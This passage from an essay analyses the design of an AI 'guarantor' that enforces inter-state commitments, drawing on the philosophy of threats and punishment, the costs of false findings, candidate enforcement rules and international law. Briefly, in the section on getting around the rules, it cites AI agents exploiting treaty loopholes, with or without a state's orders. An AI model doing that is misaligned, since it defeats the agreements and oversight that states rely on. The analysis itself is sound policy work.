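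The philosopher Alan Goldman, whom Alexander quotes, objected that warning someone of an injustice does not make it just. A man who announces that he will assault anyone who says something false does not gain a right to assault them. Alexander replies that this example fails his first condition, because people have a right to say false things. But Goldman also mentioned a society that announces it will cut off the hands of thieves, and thieves have no right to steal. Alexander answers only that Goldman has asserted the need for proportion without proving it. He makes a better point when he argues that a strict rule of proportion would forbid even minor harms, such as damage from the spikes at car park exits, when the wrong is smaller still.

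### From threatening to punishing

Warren Quinn (1985), in *The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish*, argues that punishment is at its core a practice of self-protective threats. If a community may threaten criminals to protect itself, and the threat violates nobody's rights, then punishing those who ignore it does not violate their rights either. His argument relies on imaginary "auto-retaliators", devices that identify and punish lawbreakers mechanically. Quinn held that people would have a right to use such devices, and that setting up a system of punishment is morally equivalent to using them (Cogley 2017, *Fortifying the Self-Defense Justification of Punishment*).

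If Quinn is right, the guarantor has to decide only whether the parties may make a threat, not whether to carry it out when it fails. Farrell (1990) disagrees in *The Justification of Deterrent Violence*. He argues that someone who installs an automatic device has to justify only that act, but someone who makes an ordinary threat may also have to justify carrying it out, because they still have to choose whether to do so.

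Farrell imagines two people on a desert island. One threatens to kill the other if he attempts murder. The other tries anyway, fails, and then has a complete change of heart. The intended victim has conclusive evidence that the attacker will never be a danger to anyone again. Farrell thinks the threat was permissible, and so was using a device to carry it out automatically, but self-protection cannot justify killing the attacker now. Only a belief that he deserves to die could justify it. The guarantor is in a similar position once South's reckless government has gone.

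In other cases, Farrell would allow punishment to protect the threatener's credibility. Suppose self-defence would justify locking up an attacker for six months, but the defender has threatened two years, roughly what it would take to deter another attack. The attacker can object that the defender created the problem by making the threat. Farrell answers that people who could make threats but never carry them out would be nearly defenceless once someone had ignored the first one. He therefore asks whether the whole strategy of threatening and enforcing is justified. Unlike Alexander, he limits the punishment to what would be permissible in direct self-defence. This limit would probably exclude a payment of 600 for a loss of 30.

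The credibility argument suits a guarantor well, because other parties would be watching how it treated North and South. Each time it relented without a good reason, all its other commitments would become less believable. But if it punished South for the sake of credibility, it would be hurting South partly to impress outsiders, and philosophers disagree about whether that wrongly uses the person punished. *Quinn on punishment and using persons as means* argues, against Quinn, that the right of self-protection can justify punishing someone to deter others. Even if that is correct, the credibility argument may not help in the worst case, because after a war that has destroyed one of the parties, there may be no later threats that the guarantor needs to keep credible.

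### Intending to do wrong

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) considers threats that it would plainly be wrong to carry out. In his example, a nation believes that only the threat of nuclear retaliation will prevent a nuclear attack. It cannot safely bluff, because its enemy would probably learn the truth through leaks or spies. But if the attack came, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people and the fallout might destroy the human race.

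Kavka argues that deterrent intentions can be an exception to the principle that people should not intend to do what they know to be wrong. The principle seems obvious, since a man who plans to kill his neighbour if he hears one more insult is hardly better even when the neighbour stays quiet. Kavka thinks deterrent intentions can differ because their purpose is to prevent the situation in which anyone would act on them, and because they influence other people just by existing.

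Suppose an attack would do 100 units of harm and retaliation would do another 100. If the threat cuts the chance of an attack from 10% to 1%, the expected harm falls from 10 to 2. When retaliation would double the harm, the threat has to more than halve the chance of an attack to be worthwhile. Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out, provided the stakes are high and the risk of having to act on it is small. *Devil's Bargains* points out that forming the intention might still be wrong for other reasons, such as being too risky or unlikely to succeed.

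Kavka's second paradox is that a rational and morally good person could not form the intention, because he would know that he had conclusive reasons not to act on it when the time came.

A guarantor with good moral judgement would face the same obstacle as leaders in this position, and inspectors who understood it would know that it would not retaliate. Its designers would therefore have to choose between a guarantor that can recognise a terrible act and one that is certain to retaliate. Leaders might want the second kind because it would not share their scruples. The paradox does not arise for the payment of 60, because collecting it from a state that broke the limit would not be wrong.

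### Machines and enforcers that can choose

Alexander admits that human choice may be the only important difference between his satellite and a harsh judge. He imagines a man who comes home to find crocodiles attacking a trespasser in his moat and could call them off with a whistle. If the man ought to blow the whistle, perhaps a judge ought to withhold a cruel sentence, even one the law announced in advance. Alexander leaves the question open, but adds that if human control is what makes harsh punishments wrong, people have a reason to hand them over to machines.

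Nino (1986), in *Does Consent Override Proportionality?*, asks whose voluntary act came last before the harm. A thief who falls while climbing to a flowerpot on a ninth-floor balcony has caused his own death, but a prisoner was locked up by judges and prison wardens. Cogley similarly argues that the people who install Quinn's devices only foresee the harm the devices will do, while a judge intends the punishment he imposes.

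It is hard to say which side of this line an AI guarantor would fall on. It would need judgement to establish the facts, and if it could also decide whether to go ahead with the sanction, it would resemble the man with the whistle. Its designers could instead let it judge only the facts. Nobody would then make a decision at the moment of punishment, but the designers would still be responsible if the machine did something pointless, because they left out the whistle knowing that this might happen.

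Nino's distinction between private and public devices is more useful here. A homeowner may hide his valuables without weighing them against the burglar's life. A state, in Nino's view, should not create a device that causes more harm than it prevents, whether or not a human takes the final action. A guarantor that serves two states should meet the same standard. The limit saves each state 10 a year compared with no limit. If the installation keeps the limit in place, and the states can replace it for what it is worth, the arrangement leaves them better off only if the guarantor destroys the installation less than once every five years on average.

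### What the parties agreed to

States that sign a treaty have accepted its sanction, which is more than being warned of it. For Nino, consent answers the complaint that a punishment uses one person for the benefit of others, but the punishment must still prevent more harm than it causes. He also doubts that anyone really chooses to risk a penalty far greater than anything they could gain. Under a payment of 600, a state that deliberately broke the limit would risk an average loss of 300 for a gain of 20. Few well-informed governments would do that, so a breach under such a heavy penalty is more likely to be an accident or the act of a disobedient agency.

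A guarantor might not be able to tell a deliberate breach from a clerical error. Alexander's satellite avoids this difficulty by reading minds and sparing anyone with an excuse. Alexander concedes that people who break a rule through carelessness don't know they are triggering a punishment, so his condition of adequate notice is hard to meet. He is also less sure about wrongdoers who sincerely believe they are in the right, and governments accused of breaking treaties often say they are in the right.

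The threatener's consent settles even less. North agreed to the destruction when it hoped the threat would work, and now it wants to cancel. Its earlier agreement may mean that North cannot complain about losing its own 50, but that agreement does not justify the harm to South, or to workers at the installation who never had a say.

### Mistaken findings

The guarantor may also punish a state that has done nothing wrong. Suppose an innocent state has a 2% chance each year of a false finding against it. A payment of 60 costs it 1.2 a year on average, and a payment of 600 costs 12. If the whole payment goes to the other state, each can expect to receive as much from false findings as it pays, so the main drawback is the risk. But if the guarantor destroys everything above the loss of 30, to avoid rewarding provocation, each state receives an average of 0.6 a year. Its net cost is 0.6 with the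 smaller payment and 11.4 with the larger one. The limit is worth 10 a year, so with the larger payment both states would be better off without an agreement.

False findings also weaken deterrence slightly, because a state that keeps its word may still be punished. If the chance of punishment is 50% with a breach and 2% without one, breaking the limit raises that chance by only 48 percentage points. The payment needed to charge a state, on average, for the full loss of 30 therefore rises from 60 to 62.5.

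Alexander thinks that the fallibility of courts may be a reason to avoid very harsh punishments, but not to scale them to the offence, because courts are just as fallible about theft as about murder. He overlooks that preventing a worse offence brings a larger benefit. An average loss of 12 a year might be acceptable for a limit that prevents a war, but it makes no sense for one that saves each side 10.

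The better a penalty deters breaches, the more likely it is that any given finding of a breach is false. Suppose a state deliberately breaks the limit in one year out of ten, and the guarantor makes a correct finding in 5% of years and a false one in 1.8%. About a quarter of its findings are then false. If a heavier penalty cuts deliberate breaches to one year in a hundred, correct findings fall to 0.5% of years while false ones rise to almost 2%, so four findings in five are false. A guarantor that has kept the peace for decades should therefore be especially suspicious of its own evidence when it detects a breach.

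The first guarantors would probably make more mistakes than later ones, because, as Forethought concedes, their mechanisms would be relatively untested.

### What can be reversed

A state can get its money back with interest if the guarantor still holds the money or can recover it, but it cannot get back a demolished installation. If each state has a 2% yearly chance of a false finding, the guarantor has about a one in three chance of destroying the installation by mistake within ten years.

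The guarantor could freeze a payment for a year or two before handing it over, and destroy any surplus last. If it discovered half of its false findings in that time and refunded the money, the average cost to an innocent state of a payment of 60 would fall from 1.2 a year to 0.6, not counting the inconvenience. The people Alexander asked thought it made no moral difference whether punishment came at once or a year later, so there is little reason not to wait. But a refund may come too late for a government that fell because it could not pay its bills, and this is more likely with a payment of 600.

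A punishment can also begin gently. Schelling observes that a landlord can remove tenants more easily by shutting off the utilities than by threatening to throw them out. The guarantor could close the installation for a month, then for longer, and reopen it if the finding proved to be wrong. Smaller threats are also easier to believe. A donor may not be believed if it threatens to end all aid, but it can credibly threaten a small cut after each misuse of funds. The donor has a reason to make each cut, because it shows the recipient that further misuse will be punished too. If the donor has only one large punishment, the recipient can misuse the money a little at a time without triggering it.

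Forethought suggests something similar for the great powers. As they grow, they could keep roughly to the balance they had agreed on and retaliate against small departures from it. This works only if each side can see what the other is doing, cares enough about future cooperation and cannot win everything with a single breach. Forethought worries that the balance would be too fragile, because one side might find a technology that lets it break away. The remaining threat would then have to be very large, and the guarantor might have no time to carry it out in stages.

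### Automatic nuclear retaliation

Nobody can correct a mistaken nuclear strike, and several governments have said that they want people to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France made this commitment in 2022, in a joint paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to it in November 2024. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems that called for human control.

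These statements concern nuclear weapons, so they would not stop an AI from collecting a payment or closing an installation. Where they do apply, a person makes the final decision and can always relent, which weakens the threat. Landis and Schwartzbach use Britain's letters of last resort to illustrate a binding threat, but they have to assume that the submarine commanders would obey. A commander whose country had already been destroyed might see no reason to. Governments that insist on human control accept some of that doubt in return for a chance to stop a launch ordered by mistake.

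## Rules for deciding which commitments to enforce

A guarantor will face fewer hard choices when punishment is due if it rejects the worst commitments when the parties first submit them. To do that, it needs a rule that the parties know before they draft their terms.

### Five possible rules

The simplest rule is to enforce every commitment as written. The best argument for it is that the guarantor does not have to judge anyone's terms. The parties know exactly what they will get, and no state can escape a sanction by arguing that the sanction was unwise. But under this rule North also gets its island, and every member has a reason to lodge a demand before the others do.

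Under a rule of *compensation only*, a state that breaks its promise pays only for the loss it caused. The victim gains nothing by provoking a breach, and an innocent state loses relatively little if the guarantor wrongly finds it in breach. But the rule may not deter breaches, because a payment of 30 outweighs a gain of 20 only if the guarantor proves more than two thirds of all breaches, and North and South's guarantor proves half. The rule would suit a guarantor that sees almost everything, which the first ones probably won't.

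A *legitimate interest* rule, based on the English courts' test, allows a sanction unless it is out of all proportion to an interest the other party may properly protect. The payment of 60 is allowed under this rule. A guarantor would have to apply the rule to threats as well as to breaches of contract, because otherwise it would not cover North's order about the installation.

The drawback is that sensible people will disagree about which penalties are proportionate. Article IX of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft treaty, which would restrict AI research, would require each country to set penalties that are both proportionate to the violation and sufficient to deter it. If inspectors catch one violation in twenty, deterrence may require a penalty of twenty times the offender's gain, which many judges would not consider proportionate.

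The fourth rule is to enforce only *releasable promises*, which are penalties that the states involved signed for and that the protected state can waive. The guarantor refuses to enforce any one-sided threat. It can usually apply this rule by reading the document to see who signed and who can cancel the penalty.

This rule favours payments over destruction. A state that is owed money has a reason to insist on it, but North would lose by insisting that the guarantor destroy the installation, and South knows that North will probably waive the penalty. However, the rule sets no limit on the size of a penalty, so it allows the payment of 600, and it gives a state no way to deter anyone who has not signed.

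The last rule enforces releasable promises and adds the *defence of rights*, which means it also accepts one-sided threats that only deter violations of existing rights. Kant gave the classic argument for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, he regarded coercion as a hindrance to freedom, but thought it could be justified when it hinders somebody else's violation of rights. Suppose a fourth state, West, refuses to join the guarantor and gathers troops on North's border. North could lodge an order that closes its ports to West's ships if West invades. This rule is difficult to apply because the guarantor has to know who has which rights.

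The table applies the rules to the four requests and to North's disguised threat. In that threat, North deposits 100 and loses it if South keeps the island and the installation is still standing. The last two rows are slight variants of the threat. In one, North promises the 100 to East. In the other, the 100 backs the limit instead of the demand for the island.

| What the parties lodge | As written | Compensation only | Legitimate interest | Releasable promises | Promises and defence of rights |
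|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Payment of 30 | Enforce | Enforce | Enforce | Enforce | Enforce |
| 2. Payment of 60 | Enforce | Cut to 30 | Enforce | Enforce | Enforce |
| 3. Payment of 600 | Enforce | Cut to 30 | Cut to about 60 | Enforce | Enforce |
| 4. Order to destroy the installation unless South cedes the island | Enforce | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| North forfeits 100 if it fails to destroy the installation | Enforce | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
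| North owes East 100 if it fails to destroy the installation | Enforce | Refuse | Refuse | Enforce | Enforce |
| North forfeits 100 if South breaks the limit and North fails to close a trade route | Enforce | Refuse | Enforce if proportionate | Refuse | Enforce |

Four of the rules stop North's threat in its original form and in its first disguise. But if North brings in East, two of them allow the threat, at least when read literally.

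### Getting around the rules

Members of a guarantor would probably use their own AI agents to look for gaps in its rules. *Treaty-Following AI* lists AI agents exploiting treaty loopholes, with or without a state's orders, as one of the obstacles to agreements on advanced AI.

Two states that want a payment of 600 under the compensation rule could declare that a breach causes a loss of 600. They could also count each day of a breach as a separate breach, so that twenty days at 30 a day come to 600, or call the money a fee for exceeding the limit. The guarantor can deal with the last two tricks by adding up everything a state has to pay because of one course of conduct, whatever the contract calls it, and comparing the total with the whole loss. It still has to estimate the loss itself, because the two states have agreed to overstate it.

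A party could evade the legitimate interest rule by inventing an interest. North might say that the installation endangers its people. The guarantor could then ask why North is willing to leave it standing in return for an island, since owning the island would not remove a real danger. The guarantor can test North's purpose this way from the terms alone, because they show that the demand does not match the supposed interest.

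North's contract with East is harder to detect because it looks like an ordinary promise between two members, which East has signed and can release North from. North and East will have prepared an answer if the guarantor asks about their purpose. The contract's effect is easier to establish, because the penalty gives North a new reason to harm South. South did not sign the contract and cannot cancel it, while East can cancel it but loses nothing if the installation stands.

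A guarantor could therefore refuse any penalty that gives a state a new reason to harm somebody who cannot release it from the commitment. This closes the gap, but it rules out alliances. Suppose East promises North that it will stop trading with West if West invades North, and that it will pay North 100 if it keeps trading. That penalty gives East a new reason to harm West, and West cannot release East. Yet most people would want the guarantor to enforce it. The difference is that South has a right to keep its island, while West has no right to invade. The test of effect can identify commitments that need a closer look, but to decide which of them to accept, the guarantor has to consider the parties' rights.

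The guarantor also has to read each new commitment together with those already on its register, because two terms that look harmless separately can combine into a threat, as in the escrow example.

### Threats, offers and what each side is entitled to

Suppose North has for years given South free electricity worth 50 a year, and now tells the guarantor to cut it off unless South cedes the island. North might be threatening to take something away, or offering to keep giving it in exchange for the island.

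The philosopher Robert Nozick framed this question in his 1969 article "Coercion" by comparing a proposal with a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". A threat would leave the other person worse off than the baseline if he refuses, and an offer would not. One of his examples, discussed in the lecture handout *Coercion* (2026), is a drug dealer who will supply a regular customer only if the customer beats somebody up. Nozick thought the dealer was threatening to withhold the drug, whereas a stranger who made the same proposal would only be making an offer. The handout objects that a shop raising the price of bread is making a worse offer, not a threat. On Nozick's view, North is threatening South because South has come to expect the electricity, while on the handout's view North has only changed its terms.

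"Expected" can mean what people predict or what they have a right to demand. In *Coercion*, Kiener calls these the statistical and moral baselines, and describes the example Nozick used to separate them. A slave owner who beats his slave every morning says he won't do so tomorrow if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick would use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, and since the slave would rather not be beaten at all, the proposal is a threat.

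The statistical baseline would be a bad choice for a guarantor because it rewards persistent wrongdoing. If North's navy had seized South's ships every month for years, North could "offer" to stop in return for an annual payment, and the guarantor would enforce the payment.

Nozick's way of choosing between baselines has the opposite fault. South prefers the baseline on which the electricity keeps coming, so any condition North attached to its gift would count as a threat. States that expected this would be more reluctant to give anything. As Kiener notes, other philosophers have also objected to letting the recipient's preferences determine the baseline.

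Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) offers a more useful test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises in two parts. A proposal is a threat if the person making it would leave the other worse off than he ought to be, which often means violating his rights. The threat coerces him if he also has no reasonable choice but to give in. Wertheimer needed the second part because a threat can be wrongful but trivial. A guarantor could drop the second part. A court may have to decide whether a threat was serious enough to excuse what the victim did, but a guarantor is deciding whether to enforce the threat, and it has no more reason to enforce a trivial wrongful threat than a serious one.

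By this test, North may set conditions for supplying the electricity if South has no right to it, but may not order the destruction of the installation. The guarantor should let North link the electricity to the island, even though the two are unrelated, because states often settle several unrelated matters in one package and a ban on such links would block many useful bargains. Some people will find this too lenient. Kiener describes a view on which even a legitimate act becomes an illegitimate threat when someone ties it to an unrelated demand, as when a person says he will report another's crime unless the other joins a medical trial.

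Wertheimer thought different purposes called for different baselines. In an example from another handout, *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), someone agrees to rescue a drowning man for $10,000. This is an offer compared with what would happen without the rescuer, but a threat if the rescuer has a duty to help. For a guarantor meant to protect rights, the natural baseline is what each state is entitled to. But states disagree about their entitlements, especially when they are close to conflict.

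If South seized the island from North thirty years ago, the guarantor has to decide whether the island still belongs to North and, if it does, whether North may destroy an installation to get it back. A cautious guarantor could protect only rights that both states have registered with it or that a court has confirmed. North would then get no help until somebody else had ruled on its claim. This rule favours whoever holds disputed territory now, and a state that had a good claim but no court to hear it would have a real grievance.

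Entitlements also help little where no agreement exists yet. Before North and South sign their limit, neither has a legal right to the other's restraint. North can propose the unequal plan, under which it may break the limit in three years out of ten, and say that it will otherwise carry on as before. No rule based on rights forbids this. But a guarantor that refuses one-sided orders would not bind North to reject a fairer plan, so South could hold out for one.

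The guarantor does not have to settle every borderline case. Nozick also considered an employer who says he will close his business if the workers elect a union. If he really would close but announces it to influence the vote, philosophers disagree about whether the announcement is a threat or a warning. A guarantor can leave that question open, because a party that will follow through on its own does not need an enforcer.

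### What international law already provides

International law partly settles which threats are wrongful. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state's territory or independence. *Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars* (Rasmussen, 2025) explains that a threat is unlawful if the force threatened would be. A state may therefore threaten to defend itself against an attack. If the installation stands on South's territory, North's order to blow it up would almost certainly be unlawful. So for armed force, the law draws roughly the same line as the rule that defends existing rights.

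Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids any treaty procured by an unlawful threat or use of force. This covers a case that none of the five rules would catch from the wording alone. Suppose North's army gathers on the border and South signs a treaty to pay tribute every year. South has signed, North can release South from the promise, and the document contains no threat, so a guarantor that checked only the text would collect the tribute.

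Before the First World War, treaties made under threat of force were binding. The eighteenth-century jurist Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui argued that if a state could not rely on its enemy's promises, it could be safe only by destroying that enemy completely. Hobbes also held that covenants made out of fear are valid, at least when someone makes them to save his life and no sovereign forbids them. Governments changed their minds after Japan took Manchuria in 1931 and Germany took part of Czechoslovakia under the Munich Agreement of 1938. They concluded that treating such treaties as binding let an aggressor gain legal title through military strength, and that concessions had not kept the peace.

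Burlamaqui's argument still has some force, because an aggressor that cannot keep its gains under a treaty has less reason to stop fighting. Rasmussen replies that the rule makes aggression less attractive in the first place, and that concessions often fail to end a conflict anyway. His example is the Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015 between Russia and Ukraine, which did not prevent the full-scale invasion of 2022. He also finds that peace treaties since 1945 overwhelmingly conform to Article 52, though it is hard to tell how much of this is due to the rule. He knows of no case in which a victim or another state invoked the rule against a peace treaty soon after the parties concluded it.

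Article 52 also leaves a large gap, because "force" means armed force. At the conference that drafted the convention in 1968 and 1969, the Soviet bloc and many developing countries wanted to include economic and political pressure. The industrialised democracies mostly opposed this, and the conference settled for a non-binding declaration. A guarantor that copied Article 52 would therefore still collect tribute extracted by a threat to ruin South's banks, though it would refuse to collect tribute extracted by an army.

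For breaches of existing obligations, the main guide is a set of articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. A *countermeasure* is an act that would normally break a state's obligations but is allowed in response to another state's breach. The Commission's commentary, *Countermeasures*, sets out the conditions. The injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate. It may not use force and may act only against the state responsible. Its aim must be to end the breach or obtain reparation, not to punish, and the measure should be reversible as far as possible. A state that wrongly believes it is the victim of a breach acts at its own risk.

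A countermeasure must also be commensurate with the injury, taking into account how serious the breach was and which rights were at stake. The United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality* describes two cases in which tribunals judged this. In the first, France stopped an American airline from changing planes in London on its way from the west coast, and the United States responded by suspending all Air France flights to Los Angeles. The tribunal accepted this because an important principle of American aviation policy was at stake, even though the suspension may have cost the French side more. In the second, Hungary wrongly abandoned a joint dam project, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the Danube. The International Court of Justice held that this went too far because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common river.

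Closing a trade route until South returns to the limit and pays for the damage could meet these conditions. Destroying the installation could not, because it is irreversible and would not make South comply or pay for the damage. Since North has to reopen the route once South complies, it should forfeit the 100 it staked on closing the route only if it keeps the route open while South is still in breach.

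If South has already stopped, a countermeasure can extract reparation, but not an extra sum to make up for unproven breaches. The default law is therefore close to a compensation-only rule and shares its weakness when detection is poor. But the Commission's articles allow states to replace these rules with special ones. A treaty that sets the payment at 60 would do that, and North and South would have good reason to sign it.

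### Deposits, ceilings, waiting periods and publication

Whichever rule a guarantor adopts, some practical terms can make its mistakes less costly.

With deposits, each state hands over the maximum penalty in advance, so the guarantor does not need an army to collect it, and no state can promise 600 when it has only 100. Deposits also make the cost of large penalties visible. If locking money away costs a state 2% a year in lost returns, a deposit of 60 costs it 1.2 a year and a deposit of 600 costs it 12. The limit is worth only 10 a year to each state, so a government that had to deposit 600 would see at once that the treaty was a bad bargain. However, a deposit can back a threat as well as a promise, as North's disguised threat shows, so the guarantor should accept one only for a commitment that its rule allows.

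A ceiling on penalties would block the payment of 600, which the two rules based on releasable promises would otherwise allow. The obvious ceiling is the loss divided by the chance of proof, which comes to 60 for North and South. It should apply to the total a state might lose for the same conduct, or the parties will split one penalty into several. A ceiling would also help outsiders. South would know at once if North had used East's rocket, so the ceiling on damages in the launch contract would be South's loss of 80, which is too little to keep out a cheaper rival.

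The chance of proof is hard to estimate because nobody has a list of the breaches that the guarantor missed. Members could estimate it by secretly staging harmless breaches and counting how many the guarantor finds. If the chance might be as low as one in four, the ceiling should be 120, because too low a ceiling would repeat the Philippine savers' mistake. States that want a higher ceiling, for instance to keep badly run governments out of the treaty, could state their reasons when they sign.

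Waiting periods can apply before a commitment takes effect and before the guarantor carries out a sanction. If new commitments took effect only after three months, outsiders could object and a hasty government could reconsider. The delay would stop a race to commit first only if the guarantor also treated all demands from the same period as simultaneous and cancelled those that clash. However, nobody could use the guarantor in a sudden crisis.

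The law of countermeasures suggests a sensible procedure for the guarantor to follow before it imposes a sanction. The guarantor would demand compliance, offer to negotiate, and suspend the sanction if the breach has stopped and a court with the power to decide the dispute is hearing it. A guilty state could use the delay to hide its assets, but it couldn't hide a deposit that the guarantor already holds.

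If the guarantor publishes commitments, East can learn about the launch contract before it builds a rocket, and linked commitments are easier to spot. But publishing a threat also communicates it to the victim, so the guarantor should return plainly extortionate orders without announcing them. It should publish the commitments it accepts, and perhaps those it is reviewing if outsiders have a right to comment. It would also have to keep some details secret, such as the weaknesses in South's defences that explain the size of a penalty.

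### Whether the guarantor becomes a policymaker

One objection is that a guarantor that refuses to enforce threats is making policy. States would join to have their agreements enforced, but would find the AI also judging their foreign relations. Great powers might refuse to join on those terms.

Enforcing every commitment as written is also a policy choice, and it favors states that commit first and can put up large stakes. South would be right to blame the guarantor for the loss of its island. No enforcer can avoid influencing what its members do to each other, but its designers can control how much it decides case by case and who chooses the standards it applies. If the founding states write the rule and the guarantor applies it equally to everyone, its role is closer to a court's than to a government's.

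The objection has more force against some rules than others. To apply the rule on releasable promises, the guarantor mostly needs to know who signed and who can cancel. The legitimate interest test requires it to judge what a state may care about and how much. Defending existing rights could require it to decide who owns an island, which is a highly political question. Refusing to decide would favor the present holder, who would keep the island. A guarantor that defends only registered rights makes fewer such decisions, but choosing which rights to register is still political, and its founding states will probably choose rights that suit them. States that join later may have to accept a list they did not help write.

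### Threat devices built elsewhere

The other, practical objection is that if the guarantor refuses North's order, North can build its own machine to destroy the installation or find a less scrupulous enforcer. The refusal might then only lead parties to hide their threats.

Some states would surely build a private device to bind themselves to one-sided demands. But it would be a poorer tool than the guarantor, because South has no reason to inspect North's device as it inspected the guarantor. North would also have to pay for the device and make sure that North itself could not switch it off. If the two states have promised not to bind themselves to such demands by other means, building the device would break that promise.

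The guarantor can also refuse to protect what a state gains by using a private device. Under a policy like Article 52, it would not collect annual tribute that North had extorted. The policy works less well for the island, because North needs no further help from the guarantor once South has handed the island over and North's soldiers have landed. So the policy reduces the rewards of extortion most when the victim must keep cooperating.

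None of this restrains a state that never joins. If West builds a threat device and doesn't join, a guarantor that enforces only releasable promises leaves North to respond on its own, perhaps by building a device too. A guarantor that also defends existing rights could carry out North's order to close its ports if West attacks. This is the strongest practical reason to accept some one-sided threats, and it applies mainly to rights that nearly every state already recognises, such as the right not to be invaded.
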